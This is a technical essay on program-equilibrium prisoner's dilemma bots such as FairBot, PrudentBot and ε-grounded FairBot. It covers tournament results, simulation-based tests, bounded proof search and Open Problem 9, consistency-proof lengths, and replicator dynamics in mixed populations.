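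Three of the 21 entries were CooperateBots. Their authors explained themselves in the comments on *Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results*, and their reasons had little to do with natural phenomena. One had noticed that the public discussion was mostly about enforcing cooperation, and guessed that the other programs would cooperate with a CooperateBot but might fail to cooperate with each other. Another had simulated the contest in Python using strategies from the discussion. Many of these checked whether the opponent cooperated with a CooperateBot, so an actual CooperateBot did fairly well. (This author also wanted a baseline for comparison, and didn't know Scheme, the language of the contest, well enough to write anything more complex.)

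These explanations complicate the break-even rule, which treats c and t as independent. If people expect many punishers, submitting a CooperateBot becomes more attractive, because every TatBot cooperates with it. Expecting punishers can therefore increase the number of CooperateBots that PrudentBot can exploit.

One entrant first designed a bot that, like PrudentBot, cooperated if the opponent would cooperate back and would also defect against DefectBot. The entrant then removed the DefectBot condition, because exploiting CooperateBots would make all the "justicebots" (another name for TatBot 1) defect. After seeing the three CooperateBots in the results, the entrant thought removing the condition had probably been a mistake.

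With three CooperateBots and payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, keeping the condition would have raised the entrant's score if it had turned fewer than three other entries from cooperation to defection. The actual score doesn't show whether keeping it would have helped, because the program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that used Scheme's standard command for running code. The comments don't give the number of punishers either. But another entrant reported exploiting several programs that ran simple tests like the one in the rules' example, and hadn't expected so many.

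## Tests by simulation and by chance

A TatBot finds out how its opponent treats another program by running the opponent. PrudentBot's DefectBot test could work the same way, by running the opponent's code with DefectBot as input and looking at the move. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out a practical advantage of simulation. If the opponent is a large neural network, a program can still run it, even though it may be impossible to prove anything about its output.

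### The DefectBot test on its own

One of the programs that Duclaux and colleagues matched against each other in 2026, DBot, consists of a simulated DefectBot test and nothing else.

```
DBot(X):
    if X(DefectBot) = C:
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

Here is its row in their main matrix of eight programs. OBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot. EBot is explained below.

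| Opponent | Opponent's move against DefectBot | DBot's match |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C | (D,C) |
| DefectBot | D | (C,D) |
| DBot | C | (D,D) |
| TatBot 1 | D | (C,D) |
| OBot | D | (C,D) |
| EBot | D | (C,D) |
| DupocBot | D | (C,D) or (C,C) |
| CUPOD | D | (C,C) |

DBot exploits CooperateBot, as intended. But DefectBot defects against itself, so it passes DBot's test, and DBot cooperates with it and gets 0. DBot and its own copy also defect against each other, because each cooperates with DefectBot and so fails the other's test. An entrant in the 2013 tournament noticed the same two faults in their own program and thought they were a bad sign, but left it unchanged.

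PrudentBot avoids both faults because its cooperation test makes it defect against DefectBot, which also lets it pass another PrudentBot's DefectBot test.

DBot cooperates with DupocBot, the FairBot with a limit on proof length, because DupocBot defects against DefectBot. DupocBot cooperates in return only if it finds a proof that DBot cooperates, and Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether such a proof fits within the limit. A FairBot with no limit exploits DBot, since PA can't prove that FairBot's search for a proof of DefectBot's cooperation fails.

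EBot is a more careful attempt. It defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise it cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with MirrorBot, a program that runs its opponent against MirrorBot and copies the result. EBot exploits CooperateBot, defects against DefectBot and cooperates with its own copy:

1. EBot defects against DefectBot, so the copy passes the DefectBot test.
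2. EBot also defects against CooperateBot, so the copy has to pass the MirrorBot test.
3. MirrorBot defects against DefectBot and cooperates with CooperateBot, so EBot cooperates with MirrorBot.
4. The copy therefore passes, and the outcome is (C,C).

However, EBot never checks how the opponent plays against EBot itself. TatBot 1 defects against DefectBot and cooperates with CooperateBot, so EBot cooperates with it. But TatBot 1 defects against EBot because EBot defects against CooperateBot. EBot gets 0 against TatBot 1, OBot, and a FairBot with no length limit.

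### A FairBot that runs its opponent

To check how its opponent will play against it, a program has to simulate their match, and two programs that both do this never finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids the endless loop by having the program cooperate with a small probability ε without running the simulation.

```
ε-grounded FairBot(X):
    with probability ε:
        return C
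    otherwise:
        return X(ε-grounded FairBot)
```

When two copies meet, each usually runs the other, which usually runs the first again. Every run has a chance ε of stopping the chain, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last program returns C and every program before it copies that C, so both players always cooperate when the chain ends. A chain takes 1/ε runs on average, or ten if ε is 0.1. In conversation with Oesterheld, Filan called this a little wasteful, since a smaller ε only adds more of the same runs. Oesterheld agreed and suggested that a clever compiler could detect the pattern and skip most of them.

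With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player who cooperates with probability a against an opponent who cooperates with probability b earns 1 + 2b − a on average. The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)a, so its opponent earns

1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)a.

If ε is below 1/2, this is largest when a = 1, and the opponent then gets 2. Two ε-grounded FairBots are therefore in equilibrium. (Oesterheld's payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, for which the limit on ε is 2/3.)

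Unlike the original FairBot, this one is slightly exploitable. With ε = 0.1, it cooperates with DefectBot a tenth of the time and earns 0.9 on average, while DefectBot earns 1.2. Like the original, it also fails to exploit CooperateBot, always cooperating with it and earning 2.

### PrudentBot with a threshold

The original PrudentBot defects against the ε-grounded FairBot. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and no such proof exists because this opponent sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. The opponent then copies PrudentBot's defection nine times out of ten.

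In his 2022 note on compatibility, Oesterheld repairs this by requiring only that the opponent probably defects. His PrudentBot has a threshold θ:

```
PrudentBot with threshold θ (X):
    if PA has a proof that X cooperates with this program
       and PA+1 has a proof that X defects against DefectBot
           with probability at least θ:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

Setting θ = 1 gives the original program, apart from events of probability zero. The new version cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot if and only if θ ≤ 1 − ε:

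1. Against DefectBot, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright with probability ε. Otherwise it runs DefectBot and copies its D. It therefore defects with probability exactly 1 − ε.
2. If θ > 1 − ε, the sentence "it defects with probability at least θ" is false. PA+1 is sound and can't prove it, so PrudentBot defects.
3. If θ ≤ 1 − ε, the sentence is true and has an easy proof. PA would be enough here, because the opponent contains no proof search whose failure has to be established.
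4. Only the cooperation test is then left. If PA proves that the opponent cooperates, PrudentBot cooperates.
5. If PrudentBot cooperates, so does the opponent, because it either cooperates outright or copies PrudentBot's C.
6. Lines 4 and 5 together say that if the opponent's cooperation is provable, then the opponent cooperates. By Löb's theorem it does cooperate, provably, and so does PrudentBot.

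The table shows what happens for ε = 0.1, where the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability 0.9.

| | θ = 0.9 | θ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| DefectBot test | passed | failed |
| PrudentBot's move | C | D |
| Chance that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates | 1 | 0.1 |
| PrudentBot earns | 2 | 1.2 |
| ε-grounded FairBot earns | 2 | 0.9 |

The case θ = 0.9 lies exactly on the boundary. Oesterheld correctly counts the boundary as a success in his proof and his main theorem, but his proposition, as printed, counts it as a failure.

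PA's language doesn't include probability, so Oesterheld models a random program as a deterministic one that receives an endless string of random bits. For ε = 1/8, the program cooperates unconditionally if the first three bits are all 0. A proof in PA that it defects against DefectBot with probability at least 7/8 only has to cover the other seven combinations of three bits.

PrudentBot will still reject CooperateBot, which never defects against DefectBot, as long as θ is above 0. With the usual payoffs, θ = 1/2 is the natural choice against ε-grounded FairBots. Defecting against one of them earns 1 + 2ε, which exceeds the 2 earned by mutual cooperation only if ε is above 1/2, and a PrudentBot with θ = 1/2 rejects exactly those FairBots.

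Oesterheld's compatibility theorem covers FairBot, CIMCIC (which cooperates if its own cooperation provably implies its opponent's), PrudentBot with threshold θ, and the ε-grounded FairBot. If θ ≤ 1 − ε and ε is within the limit set by the payoffs, any two of them cooperate with each other and are in equilibrium. The equilibrium holds because no program playing against any of the four can earn more than the reward for mutual cooperation. The proof that CIMCIC cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot doesn't require Löb's theorem, since the sentence "if CIMCIC cooperates, its opponent cooperates" follows directly from the opponent's code.

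This is good evidence that cooperation between such programs doesn't require them all to use the same method. But of the four, only PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot, and it does so by searching for proofs.

### Adding the test to a simulation

The obvious way to build a PrudentBot without proofs is to run the opponent against DefectBot, defect if it cooperates, and otherwise act as an ε-grounded FairBot. This exploits CooperateBot, but it fails badly against its own copy. Each run in the chain now has two ways to end it. With probability ε, the copy happens to cooperate with DefectBot during the test, and the run returns D. With probability (1 − ε)ε, the test goes well and the program then cooperates outright. The chance that the chain ends in C is therefore

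(1 − ε)/(2 − ε),

which is just under one half however small ε is. Making accidents rarer doesn't help, because the chain gets longer in proportion.

Running the test twice and defecting only if the opponent cooperates both times largely solves this problem. An accident then has probability ε² per run, and the chance of cooperating with a copy rises to (1 − ε²)/(1 + ε − ε²). That is about 91% for ε = 0.1 and 99% for ε = 0.01.

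An entrant in the 2013 tournament used this double test. According to the comments on *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the program ran its opponent twice against a disguised DefectBot, defected if the opponent cooperated both times, and otherwise played as a MimicBot. It scored 23 points, the second-lowest total of the 21 entries. When a reader ran the tournament another 100 times, the program averaged 26.4 points and came 15th, barely ahead of the three CooperateBots. These results are weak evidence about the design, since many entries played at random and the program's author had hastily cut it down after hitting portability bugs.

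The table compares average earnings for ε = 0.1 and θ = 0.9. FairBot here has no limit on proof length.

| Program | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against a copy | against FairBot | against ε-grounded FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-grounded FairBot | 2 | 0.9 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| EBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.92 |
| Simulation with double test | 3 | 0.9 | 1.91 | 0.9 | 1.96 |
| PrudentBot with threshold θ | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

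Because of the double test, FairBot doesn't cooperate with the program. The program cooperates with FairBot only if FairBot defects against DefectBot, which PA can't prove, so FairBot never finds a proof that the program will cooperate with it. PrudentBot's test requires a proof in PA+1, which PA can check, but a simulated test returns only a move, with no proof for FairBot to check.

### Tests that the opponent can recognize

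*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* also describes a disguised DefectBot that defected against everybody and still got the program with the double test to cooperate. That program was a MimicBot that also checked whether its opponent could reproduce its own code properly, in order to catch CooperateBots and programs that played at random. The DefectBot evidently didn't reveal how it would play in the real match.

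*A failed solution to open-source game theory* makes a more general objection. It starts from TatBot 1, which plays whatever move its opponent would play against CooperateBot. An opponent can beat TatBot 1 by calling the program it faces with an empty input. CooperateBot ignores the input and returns C, so the opponent cooperates. TatBot 1 crashes when it tries to run the empty input, so the opponent defects. TatBot 1 still cooperates, because the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot, and the opponent earns 3. The post concludes that an opponent can always recognize a test against a program that ignores its opponent, and can behave differently in that test. The same trick works against EBot, but it can't make the original PrudentBot accept the sucker's payoff, because PrudentBot also requires a proof about the real match.

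A test inside the real match would be harder to evade. Oesterheld mentioned to Filan that one could replace every call the opponent makes to the program with a fixed move. If that move is D, CooperateBot still cooperates and the ε-grounded FairBot mostly defects, so the test can distinguish them. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* uses C instead, to find opponents that never defect against a cooperator. Its program accepts the ε-grounded FairBot but defects against its own copy, because the copy only inspects code and contains no call to replace.

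### Predictions instead of simulations

*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* supposes that each player receives an accurate prediction of the other's move. The post first considers NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability slightly higher (by ε) than the probability it expects from its opponent. NicerBot isn't a best response to itself, because a player who cooperates with probability 1 − ε still gets full cooperation in return. According to the post, there is also no obvious way to turn NicerBot into a PrudentBot.

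It therefore uses richer predictions, in which a player learns what the opponent will do, what the opponent predicted, what the opponent expected the player to have predicted, and so on. To calculate a match, one lets the players move in turn, each seeing all the moves so far, and takes the long-run frequencies as probabilities.

In this setting, FairBot starts with C and then copies the latest move. ProbabilisticPrudentBot, the analogue of PrudentBot, starts with D, cooperates briefly, and then copies the latest move unless the record shows that the opponent cooperated despite a defection. These are the sequences of moves when it goes first.

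| Opponent | Moves of both players, in turn |
|---|---|
| Its own copy | D D C C C C C C … |
| FairBot | D D C C C C C C … |
| CooperateBot | D C C C D C D C … |

FairBot and a copy of ProbabilisticPrudentBot both answer the opening D with D, and cooperation follows. CooperateBot answers with C, and ProbabilisticPrudentBot always defects from its third move onward. ProbabilisticPrudentBot is also unexploitable, since in the long run it cooperates only when it predicts cooperation. So it matches all of PrudentBot's main results without a third party.

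A commenter pointed out that real programs would have to generate the predictions, and that no general method can do this. For example, a program could cooperate once the sequence is longer than the running time of some given computation. Its long-run behaviour would then depend on whether that computation ever halts, which is undecidable in general. An opponent could also play like FairBot on every finite sequence and defect on the infinite one. To guard against this, each player would need a proof that the other follows the rules of the framework. Two players could reach that agreement only through an argument like Löb's, which they might as well use to cooperate directly.

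### Testing the opponent in an imagined repeated game

Cooper and colleagues show how to do something similar with simulations that end. The ε-grounded FairBot sees only one earlier move. A program that ran two simulations of the match each time would usually never finish, because the runs would multiply faster than they stopped. In their solution, all the programs share one sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1.

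1. The program counts the numbers before the first one that is smaller than ε. This count is its time step.
2. At step 0 it moves without running anything.
3. At a later step it runs all the players' programs, including itself, with numbers removed from the front of the sequence. This places them at earlier steps.
4. It then chooses its move from the resulting history, as in a repeated game.

Because the programs share the sequence, their simulations all stop at the same point. Cooper and colleagues prove that, with shared randomness, such programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the others could limit that player to. The theorem is about equilibria, in which no one has submitted a CooperateBot to exploit, but the construction works with any rule for responding to the history, including one that tests the opponent. Oesterheld described such a test to Filan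 for the ordinary repeated game, in which a player follows tit-for-tat but defects once to see what happens.

Under one rule that works, the program defects at steps 0 and 1. If the opponent cooperated at step 1, just after the first defection, the program defects at every later step. Otherwise, it cooperates at steps 2 and 3 and then copies the opponent's previous move.

| Step | Against CooperateBot | Against a copy | Against tit-for-tat |
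|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (D,C) | (D,D) | (D,C) |
| 1 | (D,C) | (D,D) | (D,D) |
| 2 | (D,C) | (C,C) | (C,D) |
| 3 | (D,C) | (C,C) | (C,C) |
| 4 and later | (D,C) | (C,C) | (C,C) |

The second defection is necessary because it shows a copy of the program that the program reacts to how it is treated. If ε is 0.01, the real move falls at step 0 or 1 only about 2% of the time. The program then earns 3 against CooperateBot and about 1.98 against a copy or tit-for-tat. An opponent can't recognize the test, since a simulated program can't tell how many steps come after its own.

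A program can exploit CooperateBot by simulation and still cooperate almost always with other programs that share its random numbers. It can't do so with FairBot or PrudentBot, because both require a proof that it will cooperate, and it defects at the first step with probability ε. To accept it, they would also need a threshold in the cooperation test, and they would then sometimes receive the sucker's payoff.

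## PrudentBot with a limit on proof length

A PrudentBot that can run on a computer has to stop searching for proofs at some length k, its proof budget. FairBot behaves almost the same with such a limit, but PrudentBot may lose the cooperation of FairBot and even of a copy of itself, depending on how the programmer sets the limit.

Barasz and colleagues wrote that their tools all had bounded versions and that "with the right parameters all of our theorems will hold for such agents". Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, worked out the bounded version of the main tool, Löb's theorem, and thought that the other modal agents would probably have bounded counterparts too. In 2022, however, Critch and colleagues found it unclear whether existing results in logic were enough for all of these agents, and they asked as their Open Problem 9,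 "Does a computationally bounded version of PrudentBot exist?" They thought the problem might be easy or might require more general theory first.

### Why FairBot survives the limit

Let □ₖX mean "X has a proof of at most k symbols". FairBot's rule then becomes P ↔ □ₖQ, and Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that two such FairBots cooperate if k is large enough.

The theorem concerns a statement p(k) about the budget k, such as "two FairBots with budget k cooperate". Suppose PA proves, for all k at once, that p(k) holds if it has a proof of at most k symbols (□ₖp(k) → p(k)). Then PA proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. FairBot meets this condition because two FairBots with budget k both cooperate if there is a proof of at most k symbols that they do.

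The proof follows the usual one for Löb's theorem but also keeps track of proof lengths in symbols. It uses a length limit g(k) that grows faster than log k and much more slowly than k, and a sentence L(k) that means "if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)".

1. Suppose L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols.
2. PA can check that proof, at the cost of a longer one, and so it also proves the "if" part of L(k).
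3. Together these prove p(k). If g(k) is small enough, the whole proof fits within k symbols.
4. By assumption, p(k) is then true.
5. PA has now proved L(k) itself, for all large k at once.
6. This proof has a fixed length, and applying it to one particular k adds roughly as many symbols as k has digits. L(k) therefore does have a proof of at most g(k) symbols, and p(k) follows.

Step 2 is delicate because it depends on the cost of checking a proof. Critch expected this cost to be proportional to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound for their own system, a polynomial of degree 16, and showed that it is enough because step 2 applies only to proofs that are very short compared with k. The guarantee is crude because, ignoring constants, (log₂ k)¹⁶ stays below k only once k passes about 10³². Two real FairBots may well cooperate with far smaller budgets, but the theorem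 doesn't determine how small.

The proof of this bound takes up 96,000 of the roughly 159,000 lines of their Lean code. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code over about two months, and Lean checked every theorem. Berns's Lean library of modal agents, by contrast, sets no limit on proof length.

The two programs can have different limits on proof length. Critch proved that two different programs cooperate with each other if each cooperates upon finding a proof that the other will, both limits are above some threshold, and each program searches through somewhat longer proofs when its opponent's source code is longer.

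### Proving that a search failed

Two FairBots cooperate because their searches succeed, but PrudentBot's DefectBot test requires a proof that FairBot's search against DefectBot failed. Without a limit on proof length, this proof requires PA+1. With a limit, PA alone can prove the failure by checking every text of at most k symbols. But *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) points out that the number of candidates grows exponentially with their length. A proof that checks them all is far longer than k.

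There may be a shorter proof, but Duclaux and colleagues show that it won't always fit within k symbols. Their example, AntiBot, searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

1. If AntiBot found such a proof, it would cooperate, and the proof would have proved something false.
2. The proof system is sound, so AntiBot finds nothing and defects.
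3. "AntiBot defects against its copy" is therefore true, but it has no proof of at most k symbols.

PrudentBot needs the same kind of proof, showing which move a program makes after its search has failed. However, AntiBot is designed to be a difficult case, and the proof might be easier for FairBot's match with DefectBot.

In some matches, a symmetry gets around this problem. Critch and colleagues had left open what happens when DupocBot (FairBot with a budget) meets CUPOD, which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. An answer seemed to require reasoning about one program's search running out while the other program could not prove that it had. Duclaux and colleagues avoided this by exchanging C and D everywhere. In their system, the exchange turns each proof into another of the same length and turns DupocBot into CUPOD. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves,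 and since no program can exploit DupocBot, DupocBot defects and CUPOD cooperates for every k. The argument doesn't work for PrudentBot's matches with FairBot and with its copy, because exchanging the moves turns PrudentBot into a program that is in neither match.

### One budget for both tests

Duclaux and colleagues addressed Open Problem 9 with the most direct version of PrudentBot. It cooperates if it can find two proofs of at most k symbols each, one that its opponent cooperates with it and one that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Both searches use the same proof system as all the other programs in their library.

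They show that if this PrudentBot's DefectBot test accepts FairBot, the system has a surprisingly short proof of a statement about its own consistency. Let Con(n) be the statement "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". The argument is roughly as follows.

1. Suppose PrudentBot finds a proof of at most k symbols that FairBot defects against DefectBot.
2. This proof shows that FairBot's search failed, so that no proof of at most k symbols concludes that DefectBot cooperates.
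3. A contradiction proves everything. If there were one slightly shorter than k, a few more lines would turn it into a proof that DefectBot cooperates, still within k symbols.
4. So there is no contradiction of that length, and adding this reasoning to the proof from step 1 gives a proof of Con(n) for an n just below k.

More precisely, if PrudentBot's search succeeded, the system would prove Con(k − O(log k)) in k + O(log² k) symbols, where the O terms are small corrections needed mainly to write out the number k. Duclaux and colleagues checked this implication in Lean. They do not state the converse, so a short consistency proof would not automatically show that the search succeeds.

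What they call the bounded consistency problem is whether Con(n) has a proof of about n symbols. To their knowledge, it is open. Each Con(n) has a proof, since it is a finite check. Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that the proof needs at least n^ε symbols for some ε > 0, and Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, reports a better lower bound, on the order of n/log² n, for systems with a certain extra rule. Pudlák also showed in the 1980s that a polynomial number of symbols is enough for many theories. Freund and Pakhomov proved this for PA even when the consistency statement concerns a slightly stronger theory.

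These results leave a wide gap. For n = 1,000,000, n/log² n is about 2,500 if one ignores constants, while a polynomial such as n² gives a trillion. PrudentBot needs a proof of about n symbols, which is between the two. Even an upper bound of 2n would not be enough, because the proof could still be twice as long as the budget. The answer could also depend on the proof format, since translating between standard formats can lengthen proofs by more than a constant factor.

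*On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) explains how Friedman's bound leads back to Gödel. If a theory had a single proof that Con(n) holds for every n, substituting the number would prove each case with only about log n more symbols. The lower bound rules this out, so the theory can't prove its own consistency. The two kinds of search differ in the same way, since a single proof covers the cooperation of two FairBots at every large budget, but no single proof in PA covers all the failures of FairBot's search against DefectBot.

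### PrudentBot's results

The table gives PrudentBot's outcomes against the 14 programs that Duclaux and colleagues tried, for large k. For comparison, the first column shows the original PrudentBot, which has no limit on proof length, against opponents that also have no limit. These outcomes were worked out with tables of levels. In the second column, the proofs about failed searches are too long for the budget, and in the third they fit. Two opponents are new. CupodTrollBot defects only against CUPOD, and DIMDID defects if it can prove "if I defect, my opponent defects".

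| Opponent | No limits, with PA+1 | Budget k, proofs too long | Budget k, proofs fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | (D,C) | (D,C) | (D,C) |
| DefectBot | (D,D) | (D,D) | (D,D) |
| DupocBot (FairBot) | (C,C) | (D,D) | (C,C) |
| PrudentBot | (C,C) | (D,D) | (C,C) |
| CIMCIC | (C,C) | (D,D) | (C,C) |
| EBot | (D,C) | (D,C) | (C,C) |
| CUPOD | (D,C) | (D,C) | (D,D) |
| DIMDID | (D,C) | (D,C) | (D,D) |
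| DBot | (D,C) | (D,C) | (D,C) |
| CupodTrollBot | (D,C) | (D,C) | (D,C) |
| DupocTrollBot | (D,C) | (D,C) | (D,C) |
| TatBot 1 | (D,D) | (D,D) | (D,D) |
| OBot | (D,D) | (D,D) | (D,D) |
| DIMCID | (D,D) | (D,D) | (D,D) |
| PrudentBot's total points | 31 | 28 | 26 |

PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot in all three columns, and no program exploits PrudentBot. It cooperates with FairBot, a copy of itself, CIMCIC and EBot if the proofs fit within the budget, and with no program in the library if they are too long.

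EBot is a special case because it cooperates with PrudentBot whether or not PrudentBot cooperates back. EBot first runs PrudentBot against DefectBot and continues only if PrudentBot defects. To prove that EBot will cooperate, PrudentBot therefore has to prove that its own proof search against DefectBot fails. If that proof exceeds the length limit, PrudentBot defects and earns 3 points instead of 2.

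PrudentBot earns more in total when it cooperates with nobody than when proofs of failure are short. With short proofs, it gains one point each from FairBot, CIMCIC and its copy, but it loses one point against EBot and two each against CUPOD and DIMDID, which can now predict its defection. These totals count every opponent once, so they are weak evidence about any real population. The original PrudentBot does best because only its DefectBot test uses PA+1. This lets it recognize FairBot's failed search, while PA remains too weak for CUPOD to prove that PrudentBot defects.

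Duclaux and colleagues answer Open Problem 9 by correctly saying that the bounded program exists and giving its results, but Critch and colleagues presumably wanted a program that keeps PrudentBot's good properties. If the proofs exceed the length limit, the bounded program behaves like the PA-only variant that Barasz and colleagues warned about, and two copies of it aren't in equilibrium. Like that variant, it cooperates with a program that defects only against DefectBot's exact text, so a player who switches from PrudentBot to such a program gets 2 points instead of 1.

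For their other calculations, Duclaux and colleagues assume by default that the proofs don't fit within the budget. They present this as a convention, and none of their theorems depends on it. No one has ruled out that the proofs fit for some budgets k and not for others.

### Keeping the stronger system

Duclaux and colleagues write that with budgets "there is no stronger system to move to, only a larger budget". This describes their framework, where all programs search for proofs in the same system. But a program that halts can search for short proofs in PA+1 just as well as in PA. If PrudentBot keeps PA+1 for its DefectBot test, with the same budget k, the 2014 argument seems to go through:

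1. A single proof in PA+1 shows, for every k, that FairBot with budget k defects against DefectBot.
2. Filling in a particular k adds only a few symbols, so for large k the proof fits and FairBot passes the test.
3. PA can verify steps 1 and 2, again for all large k at once.
4. What remains of PrudentBot's rule is the cooperation test, which mirrors FairBot's own rule. Critch's theorem then gives (C,C).

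The same steps work for two PrudentBots, since PA+1 also proves that PrudentBot's search against DefectBot fails. CooperateBot still fails the test. Neither Critch and colleagues nor Duclaux and colleagues write out this argument, but it uses only Critch's theorem and the original proof. It is probably the simplest way to fulfill the 2014 promise about "the right parameters", and it would answer Open Problem 9 positively without solving the bounded consistency problem.

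### A larger budget for the DefectBot test

A programmer who wants to stay within PA can instead give the DefectBot test a much larger budget, K, and leave the cooperation test at k. Duclaux and colleagues mention a larger budget, but their proofs about PrudentBot cover only the version in which both tests have the same budget.

FairBot has only k symbols in which to prove that PrudentBot cooperates, which requires proving that PrudentBot's DefectBot test succeeds. If the proof that makes the test succeed is longer than k, FairBot can't write it down, but it only needs to prove that such a proof exists, and the proof of that can be short. If PrudentBot's limit is K = 2^(k²), then for large k it has room for a complete record of FairBot's search.

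1. PA can follow FairBot's search against DefectBot text by text. The record has fewer than K symbols and ends with FairBot's move.
2. If that move is D, the record is a proof that FairBot defects, and the DefectBot test succeeds.
3. If the move is C, FairBot has found a proof that DefectBot cooperates. This contradicts DefectBot's code, so PA is inconsistent and has a short proof of everything, including that FairBot defects. The test succeeds in this case too.
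4. PA can carry out this reasoning for all large k at once, without knowing which case holds. For a particular k, the proof that the test succeeds therefore needs only a few more symbols, and it fits within k.
5. The cooperation test is all that remains, and Critch's theorem gives (C,C) as before.

With a common budget the argument already fails at step 1, because the record doesn't fit within k.

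Two copies of this PrudentBot should also cooperate. Each has to prove that the other defects against DefectBot, which it can do by proving that the other's cooperation test fails. That test has the small budget k, so neither copy has to prove that a search of length K failed. Two versions with different budgets should cooperate if each one's K is large enough for a proof that the other's cooperation test fails against DefectBot. This resembles the rule for PrudentBots without limits, where each DefectBot test has to run in a stronger system than the other program's cooperation test.

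Against opponents that search in PA, K could probably be much smaller than 2^(k²). Con(n) has proofs of polynomial length, so a polynomial K may be enough if PA can also prove in general that these proofs exist. Against an opponent that searches in PA+1, PrudentBot would have to prove that no short proof in PA+1 reaches a contradiction. Pudlák conjectures that, in general, a theory has no polynomial-length proofs of such statements about a stronger theory. Proving this conjecture would also prove that P ≠ NP.

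No fixed K is large enough for every FairBot. Friedman's lower bound implies that the proof that a FairBot's search failed gets longer without limit as its budget grows. A FairBot with a large enough budget will therefore fail the DefectBot test, and both programs will defect. Two ordinary FairBots don't have this problem. PrudentBot could let K grow with the length of its opponent's text, but a short text can specify an enormous budget, such as 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰.

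Running time is another difficulty. Critch and colleagues point out that a program can finish quickly if it tries the most likely proofs first. This helps only when a proof exists. Against CooperateBot there is none, so PrudentBot would have to check every text of up to K symbols before defecting.

One shortcut is to run the opponent against DefectBot first and defect if it cooperates. This wouldn't change whether the opponent passes the test, but the argument above would no longer hold. FairBot would have to prove that its own run against DefectBot ends in D, not just that a proof of this exists. It would again need a proof that a search fails, which may not fit within k.

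Neither remedy settles all the undecided matches in the table. To pass the cooperation test with EBot, PrudentBot still has to prove within k symbols that its own search fails. CUPOD and DIMDID run their own searches with budget k, and changing PrudentBot's DefectBot test doesn't increase that budget.

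## Populations in which programs compete

The break-even rule for PrudentBot assumes a fixed mix of opponents. If people copy the programs that score well, the mix changes from one generation to the next. A reader commenting on the 2013 announcement argued that such a population will end up in mutual defection, whether it starts with FairBots or PrudentBots.

### The drift objection

The argument starts from a population of FairBots.

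1. A CooperateBot that appears by mutation earns 2 in every match, just as the FairBots do. Nothing selects against it, so CooperateBots can become common by chance. Biologists call this neutral drift.
2. Once CooperateBots are common enough, DefectBots exploit them and multiply, even though the remaining FairBots defect against the DefectBots.
3. The population ends up consisting of DefectBots, or of other programs that defect against each other.

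The reader thought PrudentBots would only delay this. They can drift into FairBots, and they don't punish most other kinds of exploitable program. The reader preferred copy-matching programs, which defect against every mutant.

### A model with three programs

Suppose that a population contains FairBots, CooperateBots and PrudentBots in shares f, c and p, which add up to 1. Each program meets the others at random. With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, the average earnings are:

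- FairBot: 2, because all three programs cooperate with it and it cooperates with them.
- CooperateBot: 2 − 2p, because it gets 0 from each PrudentBot.
- PrudentBot: 2 + c, because it gets 3 from each CooperateBot.

The population averages 2 − cp. In replicator dynamics, the standard model of such a process, a program's share grows or shrinks in proportion to the gap between its earnings and this average. If there are no PrudentBots, FairBot and CooperateBot earn the same, and the first step of the objection holds. If there are both PrudentBots and CooperateBots, PrudentBot earns the most and CooperateBot the least.

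FairBot also gains, because exploitation pulls the average payoff below 2. Its share grows at the rate f·cp and PrudentBot's at the rate (1 + p)·cp, so f/(1 + p) stays constant. We can therefore calculate the whole path of the population from its starting shares.

| FairBots | CooperateBots | PrudentBots | FairBot earns | CooperateBot earns | PrudentBot earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
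| 54.5% | 25.5% | 20% | 2 | 1.6 | 2.25 |
| 59.1% | 10.9% | 30% | 2 | 1.4 | 2.11 |
| 62.5% | 0% | 37.5% | 2 | – | 2 |

PrudentBot's share of the population stops growing once the CooperateBots are gone. If the population starts with 89% FairBots, 10% CooperateBots and 1% PrudentBots, PrudentBots end at only about 6%. Every match is then (C,C), and PrudentBot and FairBot both earn 2, so selection favors neither. The objection is therefore right that PrudentBots can drift into FairBots.

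A CooperateBot earns 2p less than a FairBot, so CooperateBots can't drift freely until the PrudentBots have almost disappeared. If CooperateBots later become common, a new PrudentBot has an advantage of c over the FairBots, and PrudentBots spread again.

### Adding DefectBots

With a share d of DefectBots in the population, the averages become:

| Program | Average earnings |
|---|---|
| FairBot | 2 − d |
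| PrudentBot | 2 + c − d |
| CooperateBot | 2 − 2p − 2d |
| DefectBot | 1 + 2c |

DefectBot earns more than FairBot only if CooperateBots outnumber FairBots and PrudentBots combined. In a population of FairBots, CooperateBots therefore have to drift past one half before the first DefectBot can start to spread. In a population of 100, a single CooperateBot has a 2% chance of growing to 50 copies before its line dies out, because neutral drift leaves the expected number of copies unchanged. If mutation keeps producing CooperateBots, one of their lines will eventually grow that large.

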